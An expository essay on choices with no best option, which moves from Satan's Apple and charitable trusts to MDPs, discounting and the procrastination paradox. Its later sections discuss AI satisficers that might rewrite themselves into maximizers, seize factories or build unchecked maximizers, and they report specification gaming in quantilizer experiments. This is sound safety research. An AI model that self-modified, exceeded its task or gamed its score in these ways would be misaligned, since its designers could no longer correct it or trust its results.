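In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek argue that a money pump also works against agents in cases like Satan's Apple, although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. Suppose Satan charges Eve a tenth of what each piece is worth to her. She still gains from every purchase, so she buys them all, at a total cost of 0.1, and ends up with −9.1. Satan then offers to take back the apple and let her stay in the Garden for a fee of 5. She accepts, and is back where she started but 5.1 poorer.

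If Alex's losses show that he is irrational, Eve's losses seem to show that she is too. Bartha, Barker and Hájek examine proposed solutions that rely on binding or on how an agent's deliberation develops. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

Arntzenius and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. They say that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases, a claim that doesn't affect finite ones. Hedden goes further and rejects such arguments even in finite cases if the bets are spread over time.

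How the losses arise gives some support to the narrower conclusion. After three trades, Alex has something he ranks below what he started with. Each purchase leaves Eve better off, and she is worse off only once she has made infinitely many. So we can blame Alex's loss on his ranking, whereas Eve's depends on a series with no last step.

But some finite series are nearly as troubling. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears an electric device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each delivering slightly more current than the last. Every week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers to move up. Yet he would rather stay at 0 than end in excruciating pain at 1,000. His preferences are cyclic like Alex's, but each one seems as sensible as Eve's preference for another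 piece. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers widely agree that he should stop at some point.

### When a threshold makes an agent stop

A satisficer might hope to save Eve by telling her when she has enough. Suppose Eve may stop once she is within 0.01 of the supremum. On Meacham's numbers, she reaches that point after seven pieces, which are worth 127/128. Donald could never stop under the same standard, because his totals have no upper bound. A fixed level, such as half the apple for Eve and a total of 1,000 for Donald, works for both.

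But a threshold that only permits Eve to stop doesn't give her a reason to. If she has enough after the seventh piece, she will also have enough after the eighth and the ninth, and as long as she wants more apple, she has a reason to take each one. Slote's view has this limitation because it permits people to turn down something better but doesn't require them to. So does the view Tucker sets out, on which her reason to take another piece justifies taking it but no longer requires her to. A satisficer who accepts either view can deny that rationality requires Eve to lose the Garden, but has to admit that rationality permits her to take every piece that leads to losing it.

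The satisficer could apply the threshold to whole plans. This would rule out the ruinous plan of taking every piece, which is not good enough. But Eve still has to carry out the plan she chooses. If she prefers more apple and plans to stop at a million pieces, she will want to abandon that plan as soon as Satan offers her the next one.

The case is different if Eve's aim can be fully met. Suppose she wants only three quarters of the apple, for a pie. After two pieces she has everything she wants, so the third doesn't tempt her. She is a satisficer in Tucker's strict sense, like the historian who wanted eighty years to finish her book. The historian's sister wanted as many years as possible. If she set a limit of eighty and the genie offered her one more year at a time, she would still want the eighty-first as much as the eightieth.

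Even the Eve who is making a pie has no reason to refuse a third piece if she considers it by itself. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a man in a similar position. Fred must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times, and he wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer makes any difference to the prize, so he is always indifferent, and he could end up saying "0" every time. They think that if he can form an intention to say "1" every time, and this would make him more likely to win, he is irrational not to form it. By the same reasoning, Eve should intend to stop after two pieces. She will never have a reason to abandon that intention, whereas someone who wants more apple has one at every offer. (Dreier's tiny lapses would still ruin her.)

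Donald's aims could give him a positive reason to stop. Suppose he wants a thousand days in Heaven and, provided he gets them, as little time in Hell as possible. After 500 deals God owes him the thousand days, and another deal would only add a day in Hell. But then 500 is the best number of deals, so he is no longer in an ever-better case.

Simon's searcher takes the first alternative that meets her aspiration, so his rule, unlike a list of acceptable results, determines when she stops. She has good reason to follow it, because further searching takes effort and may turn up nothing better. Eve, however, knows that the next piece is there and that taking it requires no effort. If she raises her aspiration every time she reaches it, as Schmidtz's house hunter might, Simon's rule won't stop her either.

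### When should a charity spend its money?

Charities can face a realistic version of this problem. *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (Landesman 1995) discusses altruistic maximizers who face an infinite series of ever-better options and no best choice. Suppose a trust has $1 million, which earns 5 percent a year. It can help one person for $1,000 today, and that cost rises by 2 percent a year. Each year the trust waits, the number of people it can help grows by about 3 percent (1.05/1.02 ≈ 1.029).

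| Years of waiting | Value of the fund | Cost of helping one person | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | $11.5 million | $2,692 | about 4,260 |
| 100 | $131.5 million | $7,245 | about 18,150 |
| 200 | $17.3 billion | $52,485 | about 329,500 |
| Forever | grows without limit | grows without limit | 0 |

*The philanthropist's paradox*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a donor who tells the executors of his trust to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible. Every year they have a reason to wait, and because his instruction makes them act on it each time, they never spend the money and help nobody.

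Unlike Eve, a founder can often use the law to bind the people who decide later. *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* notes that charitable trusts can last forever, with their assets still subject to the founder's wishes. She could require the trustees to spend everything by a certain date. This prevents endless delay, but a later date would always have helped more people. To help the 4,000 people in her home town, she can choose a date 48 years away, when the fund will be large enough, but she has no such stopping point if she wants to help as many people as possible. She also can't defend an early date by saying she is content with less, because other people would go without help.

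The trustees could instead spend a fixed share of the fund every year and keep the trust going. Spending 2 percent helps 20 people in the first year, and spending 1 percent helps 10. But the fund grows faster if they spend less, so after about 69 years the 1 percent policy helps more people every year from then on. Half a percent would eventually overtake 1 percent in the same way. Trustees who care most about the distant future can always do better with a smaller share, unless they reduce it to zero and help nobody.

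Only 8 to 10 percent of foundations choose to spend everything and close, according to a paper from the Aspen Institute. The rest are not necessarily caught in the paradox, since a permanent foundation can make grants every year. But the incentives favor delay. American charitable institutions control more than a trillion dollars, according to Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*. Galle argues that the law strongly encourages them to save even when current needs are great, because their tax benefits are worth more the longer they leave the money unspent. Pendergraft (2022), in *Assessing the Perpetual Charitable Trust*, describes a trust for a small boarding school for low-income students. The endowment has reached $12 billion, and some people wonder whether more urgent needs should come first.

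The urgency of a cause can be a reason to spend soon. *Considering the Question of Perpetuity* (1999), from the National Center for Family Philanthropy, suggests that AIDS research or fighting global warming might need money immediately, while scholarships or housing for the poor might merit support over a long period. *The philanthropist's paradox* mentions other practical reasons to give now: donors who wait may never get around to giving, and the Earth might be destroyed before they do. But they may also know more later about how to do good.

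If the trust in the example also has a constant yearly risk of losing everything, waiting is worthwhile only if that risk is below about 2.9 percent. Discounting future benefits has a similar effect. Someone who thinks a benefit next year is worth 98 percent of the same benefit today should still wait, because 1.029 × 0.98 is about 1.009. At 97 percent, she should spend the money immediately.

With constant rates like these, the trustees should either spend at once or wait forever. A date in between can be best only if something changes over time. For example, the cost of helping people might rise by 2 percent in the first year, 2.1 percent in the second, 2.2 percent in the third, and so on. After 30 years it would be rising as fast as the fund, and the trustees should spend the money then.

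The essay suggests two other ways the waiting could end. The fund might grow large enough to solve all the world's problems, after which further growth would be useless. This won't happen if the cost of solving them grows faster than the fund. Alternatively, the universe will eventually end, so the trustees should spend the money while there are still people to help. That restores a best date, though it may be billions of years away.

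A best date can also change as it approaches. In the essay's example, a donor cares only about people who exist when he makes his decision. Suppose his fund doubles every fifty years, 1 percent of the original population dies each year, and the good he can do is proportional to the share still alive. Giving after about 28 years is then best, and does about 6 percent more good than giving immediately. But when that date comes, he will also care about everyone born in the meantime, and by the same calculation it will be best to wait another 28 years. He could bind himself legally to the original date, though he would resent it later. At the start, he wouldn't have agreed that a further delay would be better, because he didn't yet care about the people it would help. Eve, by contrast, would have known even as she bound herself to take a million pieces that one more would be better.

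## What does a planning algorithm do when no optimal policy exists?

Computer programs that plan also choose step by step. Researchers usually describe the task as a *Markov decision process*, which is always in some *state*, such as a robot's position and battery charge. In each state the program, or *agent*, takes one of the available *actions*. It then receives a number called a *reward* and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each new state depends only on the old state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state. A policy is *optimal* if, from every starting state, its expected total reward is at least as high as any other policy's.

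Designers often *discount* later rewards, which means multiplying each reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in a hundred steps counts for about 0.37.

### When an optimal policy exists

A problem with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy whether the objective is discounted reward, average reward per step, or total reward over a fixed number of steps, according to *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025). In the discounted case, at least one optimal policy takes the same action every time it reaches a given state. With ten states and two actions in each, there are only 1,024 such policies, so a planner could in principle compare them all. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) cites a theorem from Puterman's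 textbook that extends the guarantee to undiscounted totals, as long as the totals are well defined.

The guarantee can fail if there are infinitely many actions. This happens in the lifespan offer, which has one state and an action for every number. Discounting doesn't help there, because the agent makes only one choice. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives a subtler example, in which the agent picks a whole number *n* and gets a prize of *n* with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise a prize of 1. The expected prize is 2 − 1/*n*, which rises toward 2 without reaching it. The agent can also take an action that serves as the limit of picking larger and larger numbers, but it pays only 1.

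An optimal policy may also fail to exist when there are infinitely many states, even if the agent has only two actions. For example, a robot on rung *n* of an endless ladder can either climb one rung or jump for a goal, which it reaches with probability 1 − 1/*n*. Its chances are always better one rung higher, so no rung is the best one to jump from, but if it only climbs, it never reaches the goal. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) confirms that optimal strategies need not exist in infinite models, even for a goal this simple.

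Finite models always have an optimal policy under the usual ways of adding up rewards, but not under every way. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies weightings that give every single step a weight of zero, so that only the long-run pattern of rewards counts. Earlier work by Neyman implies that an optimal policy exists if the weighting respects the time value of money, roughly the principle that getting a reward sooner is never worse. Flesch and colleagues construct a weighting that violates this principle and under which a finite model has no optimal policy, even a randomized one.

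### An agent that may wait or cash in

Suppose an agent can either wait or cash in at each step. Cashing in at step *t* pays *t* and ends the process, and waiting pays nothing. Without discounting, this is EverBetter Wine as a decision process, so no step is the best one to cash in at, and waiting forever is worst. The process has infinitely many states, because the payoff for cashing in depends on the step and so each step is a separate state.

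*Value iteration*, a standard planning method, estimates how much the agent can still get from each state and repeatedly revises those estimates. Each round replaces a state's estimate with the larger of the payoff for cashing in now and the current estimate for the next state. If every estimate starts at zero, the estimate for step *t* is *t* after one round, *t* + 1 after two, and *t* + *k* − 1 after *k*, so the estimates never settle.

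The estimates do settle if cashing in pays 1 − 1/*t* instead, a version that Wyeth and Hutter (2025) discuss in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Every state's estimate then approaches 1, which is correct, because 1 is the supremum of what the agent can get. But an agent that acts on these correct values waits forever and gets nothing, because at every step cashing in pays less than 1 and waiting has an estimated value of 1.

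### How the usual settings choose a stopping time

Designers can prevent this by fixing a horizon of *H* steps, after which no reward counts. The agent can then plan backward from the end. At step *H* it should cash in, because later rewards don't count. At step *H* − 1 it can get *H* − 1 now or *H* by waiting one more step, so it should wait. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the agent cashes in at step *H*.

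A horizon that moves forward with the agent doesn't work. If the agent considers only the current step and the next one, its best plan at step 1 is to cash in at step 2. At step 2, its best plan is to cash in at step 3, and this repeats at every step, so it never cashes in. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) describes an agent with a similar two-step horizon that delays indefinitely and receives nothing. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also use a moving horizon, but they seldom seem to have this problem, presumably because most games don't reward delay this way.

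An agent can make the same mistake with some forms of discounting. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) simulated an agent that could take a small reward immediately or move away to collect a better one later. At every step it planned to take the small reward once more and then leave, so it never left.

Discounting by a constant factor avoids this. Cashing in at step *t* has a discounted value of *t*γᵗ, so waiting one more step is better only if (*t* + 1)γ is greater than *t*, which means *t* must be less than γ/(1 − γ). That limit is 99 when γ is 0.99, so steps 99 and 100 tie for best. When γ is 0.999, steps 999 and 1,000 tie. At step 50, the discounting has changed the value of every remaining option by the same factor, so the agent has no reason to change its plan and, unlike Eve with her apple, doesn't need to bind itself.

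Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) considers discounts that make an agent more farsighted as it ages, such as giving step *t* a weight of 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)). The designers then don't have to pick a time scale in advance. Hutter finds this appealing partly because people of age *k* seldom plan more than about *k* years ahead. But an agent with this weighting would take its payoff at step 1, because a payoff of *t* at step *t* is worth only 1/(*t* + 1).

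The table shows when the agent should cash in under each setting if the payoff is *t*, is 1 − 1/*t*, or grows by 2 percent a step.

| Setting | Payoff *t* | Payoff 1 − 1/*t* | Payoff growing 2% a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon of 100 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving horizon of two steps | never cashes in | never cashes in | never cashes in |
| γ = 0.99 | 99 or 100 | 10 or 11 | no best step |
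| γ = 0.999 | 999 or 1,000 | 32 | no best step |
| Weight 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) | 1 | 2 | no best step |

Discounting fails in the last column because the payoff, like the charitable trust's fund, grows faster than the discount shrinks it. When γ is 0.99, each further step multiplies the discounted value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01. When γ is 0.98, the product is slightly below 1, so the agent should cash in immediately.

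Averaging the reward over an endless life doesn't help either. The agent collects a reward at most once, so its average reward is zero no matter when it collects, or whether it does at all.

### Are horizons and discount factors thresholds?

A designer who sets γ to 0.99 has in effect decided that 99 steps of waiting are enough. She may not realize this if she picked the number because other people use it or because it made her program learn faster. Hutter says it is "an illusion" that geometric discounting, which uses a constant factor, involves no arbitrary lifetime or horizon. Rewards beyond a certain distance hardly count, so an agent with γ at 0.95 can't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that a task with no finite length has no unique optimal way to trade off early rewards against later ones, so someone has to choose a discounting scheme.

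A discount factor is a strange standard for "good enough" because it depends on the payoff's percentage growth per step, not on a target amount or a distance from the best option. With γ at 0.99, the agent waits as long as the next step would raise the payoff by more than about 1.01 percent. If cashing in came with a bonus of 1,000, one more step would add only about a tenth of a percent, so the agent would take 1,001 at once. If the payoffs were instead ten times as large, it would wait as long as it did without the bonus and collect 990 or 1,000. A designer who thinks 500 units would be enough can't express this with a discount factor unless she knows in advance how the payoffs will grow.

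Designers can defend a discount factor if it represents a real risk. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), discounting can model a process that ends with probability 1 − γ at any step, such as a robot that may break down. If the robot has a 1 percent chance of breaking down at each step, waiting until step 99 or 100 has the highest expected payoff, for the same reason that the mortal wine owner should drink after about 27 years.

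This defense requires γ to match the actual risk. If the robot breaks down only once in a thousand steps but its designer leaves γ at 0.99, it will cash in at step 99 or 100, for an expected payoff of about 90. Waiting until step 999 would raise the expected payoff to about 368.

A real penalty for waiting can also justify stopping. If the payoff at step *t* is 1 − 1/*t* and each step of waiting subtracts 0.0001, the agent should stop at step 100, because waiting another step would raise the payoff by less than the penalty. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) develops methods for deciding when to stop that don't rely on discounting, and mentions sampling, routing and reinforcement learning among the areas where such problems arise.

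In many finite problems, the exact discount factor matters little. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how the possible factors divide into finitely many intervals, each with the same optimal policies throughout. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each reasoning task as a process with a finite horizon. For any finite collection of such tasks, any factor close enough to 1 gives policies that are also optimal without discounting. In the wait-or-cash-in problem with payoff *t*, no factor is close enough, because the best step at which to cash in changes infinitely many times before 1, at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

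Discounting can also distort choices that were easy without it. If the agent could cash in only at step 99 or step 500, with no risk or penalty for waiting, step 500 would plainly be better. But with γ at 0.99, the payoff at step 500 counts for about 3.3, compared with 36.6 at step 99. Forethought's *Evaluating the Infinite* objects to discounting value merely because it comes later, and to bounding utility, because these workarounds for infinite cases change how we rank finite ones. It recommends a richer system of infinite numbers instead. That might help compare infinite totals, but an agent that can cash in at any step would still have no best step, because every finite payoff would still be smaller than the next.

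### Near-optimal policies

When no policy is optimal, researchers often look for a near-optimal (ε-optimal) one, whose value is within ε of the supremum. This formalizes "good enough" as a threshold relative to the supremum. If cashing in at step *t* yields a reward of 1 − 1/*t*, the supremum is 1, so with ε = 0.01 the agent may cash in at step 100 or later.

Like other comparative thresholds, ε-optimality permits nothing when the payoff for cashing in at step *t* is *t* and there is no discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the supremum is finite, about 36.6, and cashing in at any step from 78 to 124 comes within 1 of it. "Near-optimal" then means within ε of the best discounted value, and the designer chooses both γ and ε. The undiscounted payoff still has no maximum, so an agent that stops at step 78 is not near-optimal in the original problem.

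A near-optimal policy may also need more memory than one would expect. If the agent can't observe the step number, it has to count steps to cash in at step 100. It could instead cash in with probability 0.001 at each step, which needs no memory and has an expected payoff of about 0.993 when the payoff at step *t* is 1 − 1/*t*.

In other problems, an agent may need more memory to get close to the supremum. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that must visit certain states infinitely often. It answers a question from 1979 by showing that an agent can't always get within ε of the supremum if its decisions depend only on its current state and the number of steps so far. One extra bit of memory is enough. With some other objectives, near-optimal strategies also need infinite memory, such as a counter with no upper limit.

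Near-optimality is also a common goal in the theory of general agents, which have to learn about an environment while acting in it. The best-known is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim, 2026) introduces an agent that, unlike AIXI, doesn't model its environment, and proves that this agent is asymptotically ε-optimal, which roughly means that its policy eventually gets within ε of the best achievable value. The guarantee covers only the long run, so the agent may still make serious mistakes early on.

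### Lazy immortal agents

Hutter uses a version of the wait-or-cash-in problem to show what can go wrong when a general agent has no horizon. An agent gets a single reward of (*k* − 1)/*k* if it first switches to a certain action in cycle *k*. If it will live for *m* cycles, it should switch in cycle *m*. In the limit as *m* increases, the agent never switches and gets nothing, although it could have got a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

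Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that can repeatedly work for √*l* consecutive days and then take *l* days of holiday. Only the holidays are rewarding. With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 73 days of holiday. A longer life calls for a longer first stretch of work, so an agent that plans for an unlimited life never takes a holiday.

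A long finite lifetime would solve the problem, but Hutter notes that designers seldom know how long an agent will run, because that often depends on how well it performs. He was unsure whether the choice among large enough horizons would matter little or become a central problem for planning.

Wyeth and Hutter offer a more general solution that doesn't require discounted rewards. They let the designers assign a utility to each whole history of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy exists if this utility function is continuous. Roughly, continuity means that longer beginnings of a history determine its utility ever more precisely. The problem where an agent can collect 1 − 1/*t* at step *t* fails this condition, because after a million steps of waiting, the agent's utility could still be almost 1 if it eventually collects, or 0 if it never does.

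Requiring the utility function to be continuous is a broader condition than discounting, but it has a similar effect. The agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, so continuity implies that for any margin, there is some step after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. Designers don't have to choose a discount factor, but they still have to make the distant future matter less and less.

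### The procrastination paradox

The agents so far postpone because a later reward is larger, but an agent may also postpone forever when it gains nothing by waiting. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave the decision to its successor, which is the same program one step later. Pressing immediately is optimal, so this isn't an ever-better case.

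But suppose the agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button, its successor will either press it or prove that someone will press it later. In both cases the button gets pressed, so the agent doesn't need to press it now. Every successor can reason the same way, each relying on a proof that a later agent will press the button, and then none of them presses it.

Fallenstein and Soares make this precise with agents that depart from a default action only when they can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To justify leaving the button for its successor to press, an agent has to assume that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, that system then implies its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so it can prove anything, including that someone will press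 the button.

The agents could instead use the standard axioms of set theory, which don't justify this assumption. An agent whose default is to press the button will then press it, because it can't prove that waiting is just as good. But it also can't justify harmless changes to its own code if its successor would rely on proofs in the same system. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Löbian obstacle* and want a solution that doesn't bring back the paradox.

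One approach is to let each agent trust only successors with weaker systems. An agent that starts with the seventh system in such a series can hand over its decision seven times, and the last agent then has to press the button, so the designers have in effect set a horizon of seven steps.

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of systems, each proving that the next one is sound. If such systems include ordinary arithmetic, they have only nonstandard models, which means they can be true only of number systems with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. The statement "someone presses the button at step *n*" could then be true for one of the extra numbers even though nobody presses it at any step that ever arrives.

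The agents can avoid this result by trusting each other about fewer things. An endless series of sound systems is possible if each agent trusts its successor only about claims whose failure a computer could detect at some particular step, such as the claim that the agent never destroys the world. This excludes "Someone will eventually press the button", because no amount of waiting can show it to be false. Discounting makes comparisons of total reward checkable in this way, because the rewards after any given step can add at most a known amount, which shrinks toward zero. Fallenstein and Soares consider this only a partial solution.

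The paradox can arise without formal proofs. The Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* replaces proofs with an oracle that estimates what programs will do, including programs that consult it. The oracle can predict with certainty, without inconsistency, that someone will press the button, even though no agent ever presses it. The post reports a suggestion to require continuous utility functions, so that very late actions matter little. One commenter doubts that we always want this, since it would make a wonderful civilization that lasts for some finite time almost as good as one that never ends.

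Another reader doubts that real agents could pass a decision along forever, and finds it hard to take the problem seriously. The reply is that people see at once that the button won't get pressed unless someone presses it, so a theory of reasoning that misses this lacks something we would want an AI to have. More recently, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that agents that must verify changes to themselves face a self-reference problem that better performance measures can't remove. It proposes limiting how much computation each evaluation may use and how many changes the agent may consider.

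An agent can more simply assume that if it doesn't act now, it never will. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* uses this assumption to resolve an earlier "procrastinator paradox" about chores such as washing the dishes. An agent that makes this assumption presses the button immediately. In the wait-or-cash-in problem, however, it compares a payoff of 1 with nothing, so it cashes in at step 1.

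## Can an artificial agent be built to aim at enough?

A horizon or a discount factor makes an agent stop, but only as a side effect of how the agent weighs time. A designer who thinks 100 units are enough might prefer to give the agent an explicit target *t* and score each outcome by whether it reaches *t*.

### Targets under uncertainty

Suppose an agent has to make 100 paperclips, and its designer scores an outcome as 1 if there are at least 100 and as 0 otherwise. A thousand paperclips score no higher than 100, so the outcomes no longer form an ever-better series. But the agent can't be certain it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or some clips may be faulty. If it maximizes its expected score, it maximizes its probability of success, which it can usually raise a little by checking again or making a few spares.

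For example, suppose there is an even chance that the first batch is short, and each check halves the remaining chance of a shortfall. After *n* checks the probability of success is 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Ten checks bring it above 99.95 percent, but every further check raises it again, so the agent is back in an ever-better case, this time among probabilities. If it must finish checking before it delivers the clips, it may never deliver them.

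The designer could penalize the agent for each check. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, it should stop after eight, because the ninth would add slightly less than that to its chance of success. This works only for drawbacks that she remembers to include. If she forgets that other people need the electricity, the agent has no reason to save any.

She could instead let the agent stop once success is probable enough. With a standard of 99 percent, six checks are enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a similar agent that values every paperclip equally and has a target expected utility of 9. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten paperclips, it has reached its target and needn't keep counting.

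A commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that an agent with a target for the average number of paperclips may accept a plan that will almost certainly produce none. For example, a plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips yields ten on average. The designer can prevent this by counting at most nine paperclips per outcome when taking the average, which makes the long shot nearly worthless. But then the agent is maximizing again, which gives it a reason to check its nine paperclips forever.

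### Can a satisficer turn into a maximizer?

Armstrong worries mainly about an agent that can rewrite its own program. Such an agent could work out a complicated plan for reaching its target, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and then plan as one. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So unless others would penalize the agent for being a maximizer, becoming one should give it at least as much expected utility as remaining a satisficer. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their programmers rule out every version of this strategy.

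Another commenter gave a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer on a game show, has a target of an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and she gets ten if she declines. She would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximizer would decline the nine to get ten, so it expects nine. Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

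Sally could also reach her target by committing to decline the first prize, much as Eve might commit to a certain number of pieces of apple. She wouldn't have to change what she values or how she makes any other decision. Armstrong uses the example to argue that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would behave like a maximizer in many situations. But this depends on how demanding the target is. If Sally's target were 8.5, she could reach it without changing anything.

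The argument also assumes that a maximizer has a best option to choose. When every option has a better one, becoming a maximizer may be a bad way to get enough. In the wait-or-cash-in problem with payoff *t*, for example, a satisficer with a target of 100 would do better to cash in at step 100 than to become a maximizer that may wait forever.

The argument does establish that all plans that reach the target are equally acceptable to the agent. An agent that accepts anything above *t* could make its paperclips with one machine or seize every factory in the country. It could also build a separate maximizer to do the work, and one commenter warned that the maximizer might carry on after the original agent had reached its target. Another commenter suggested that a satisficer might prefer modest plans because they provoke less opposition, which is possible, but its target doesn't require it to.

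Giving the agent additional rules can have strange effects. Someone proposed that it should also avoid letting its expected utility fall below the target later. Armstrong replied that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, because its expected utility would never fall without new information.

### Choosing at random from what people might do

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that does specify how the agent should choose. MIRI, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, describes her *quantilizer* in *New paper* (2015). The quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the base distribution's relative probabilities.

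Suppose option *n* is worth *n* and has a base probability of 1/2ⁿ. The options from 4 up have a total probability of 1/16 + 1/32 + ..., which is 1/8. If *q* is 1/8, the agent picks 4 half the time, 5 a quarter of the time, and so on. It gets 5 on average, compared with 2 under the base distribution. This works without a best option because the agent only has to find where the top eighth begins.

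This design is attractive because it limits expected cost, even when the designer didn't think of every possible cost. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states that a quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with *q* at 1/8 would cause one at most eight times in a million. According to MIRI, no other strategy that limits costs in this way does better.

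| *q* | Picks from options | Average value | Limit on expected cost, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and up | 2 | 1 time |
| 1/2 | 2 and up | 3 | 2 times |
| 1/8 | 4 and up | 5 | 8 times |
| 1/128 | 8 and up | 9 | 128 times |
| 1/1,024 | 11 and up | 12 | 1,024 times |

Each time the designer halves *q*, she adds 1 to the average value and doubles the limit on cost. If she ignores the cost, a smaller *q* is always better and choosing *q* is itself an ever-better case, but the cost gives her a reason to stop. Suppose she knows that following the base distribution has hidden costs of at most 0.01 on average. With *q* at 1/128, the average value minus hidden costs is then at least 9 − 1.28, or 7.72. This minimum falls to 7.44 if she halves *q* to 1/256, and to 7.36 if she doubles it to 1/64.

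The design also partly answers Armstrong. If people would almost never build a maximizer to do their work, a quantilizer will seldom build one either, even if doing so would greatly increase its expected utility.

But all of this depends on a safe base distribution. If a tenth of the actions in it are harmful and these also score highest, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 will choose only harmful actions. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Repetition also weakens the limit itself. An agent that picks from the top eighth at each of ten steps may follow a particular harmful sequence 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times as often as the base distribution would. Choosing a complete ten-step plan at the start keeps the limit at eight, but then the agent has to stick to the plan.

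### How quantilizers did in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line quickly but was scored on how far to the right it was. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which the designer wanted the agent to score highly without using a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers.

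For each task, Carey compared an agent that maximized the score it was given, an agent that imitated recordings of people doing the task, and quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring recordings. Carey had 901 recordings for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

The maximizers got high scores but did the tasks badly. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer also hopped much better than the plain imitator, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

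The theory didn't predict this pattern. Carey shows that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the score leaves out things that can make an outcome much worse but only slightly better, if at all. When the omitted things can do limited harm but unlimited good, either imitation or maximizing has a better guarantee. Pinball was the only task that met the condition for quantilizers, yet they did best with the hopping robot. Carey points out that a quantilizer trained on a sample of recordings only approximates the one in the theorems. One percent of 380 pinball games, for instance, gives it only about four games to learn from.

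These results suggest that picking from the better human attempts can prevent some of the failures of maximizing, but they don't show that it is safer than copying people. A quantilizer also has no threshold for what counts as good enough, so it picks from the top eighth even if every option in the base distribution is excellent.

### Aiming at a value instead of a minimum

Another design aims at a particular value and treats overshooting as a miss. Suppose an agent's aspiration is an expected value of 10, and it has one option worth 5 and another worth 20. It can take the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which gives it 10 on average. The agent needs only one option on each side of its aspiration, so this works even if there are also options worth 50, 500 and so on without end.

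Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend this idea to choices made step by step. The work is connected with SatisfIA, a project on agents that don't maximize. A user describes the task with one or more quantities, such as the number of oranges bought and the money spent, and states which combinations of expected totals are acceptable. For example, she can ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent then proceeds as follows:

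1. Before it acts, it finds some reference policies whose expected totals surround an acceptable point. For one quantity it needs two, one on each side, and for *d* quantities it needs *d* + 1.
2. In each state it picks one candidate action freely, and others that pull the expected totals in different directions.
3. It gives each candidate an aspiration that the agent could still meet after taking that action.
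4. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that their aspirations average out to an acceptable total, making the freely chosen action as likely as it can.
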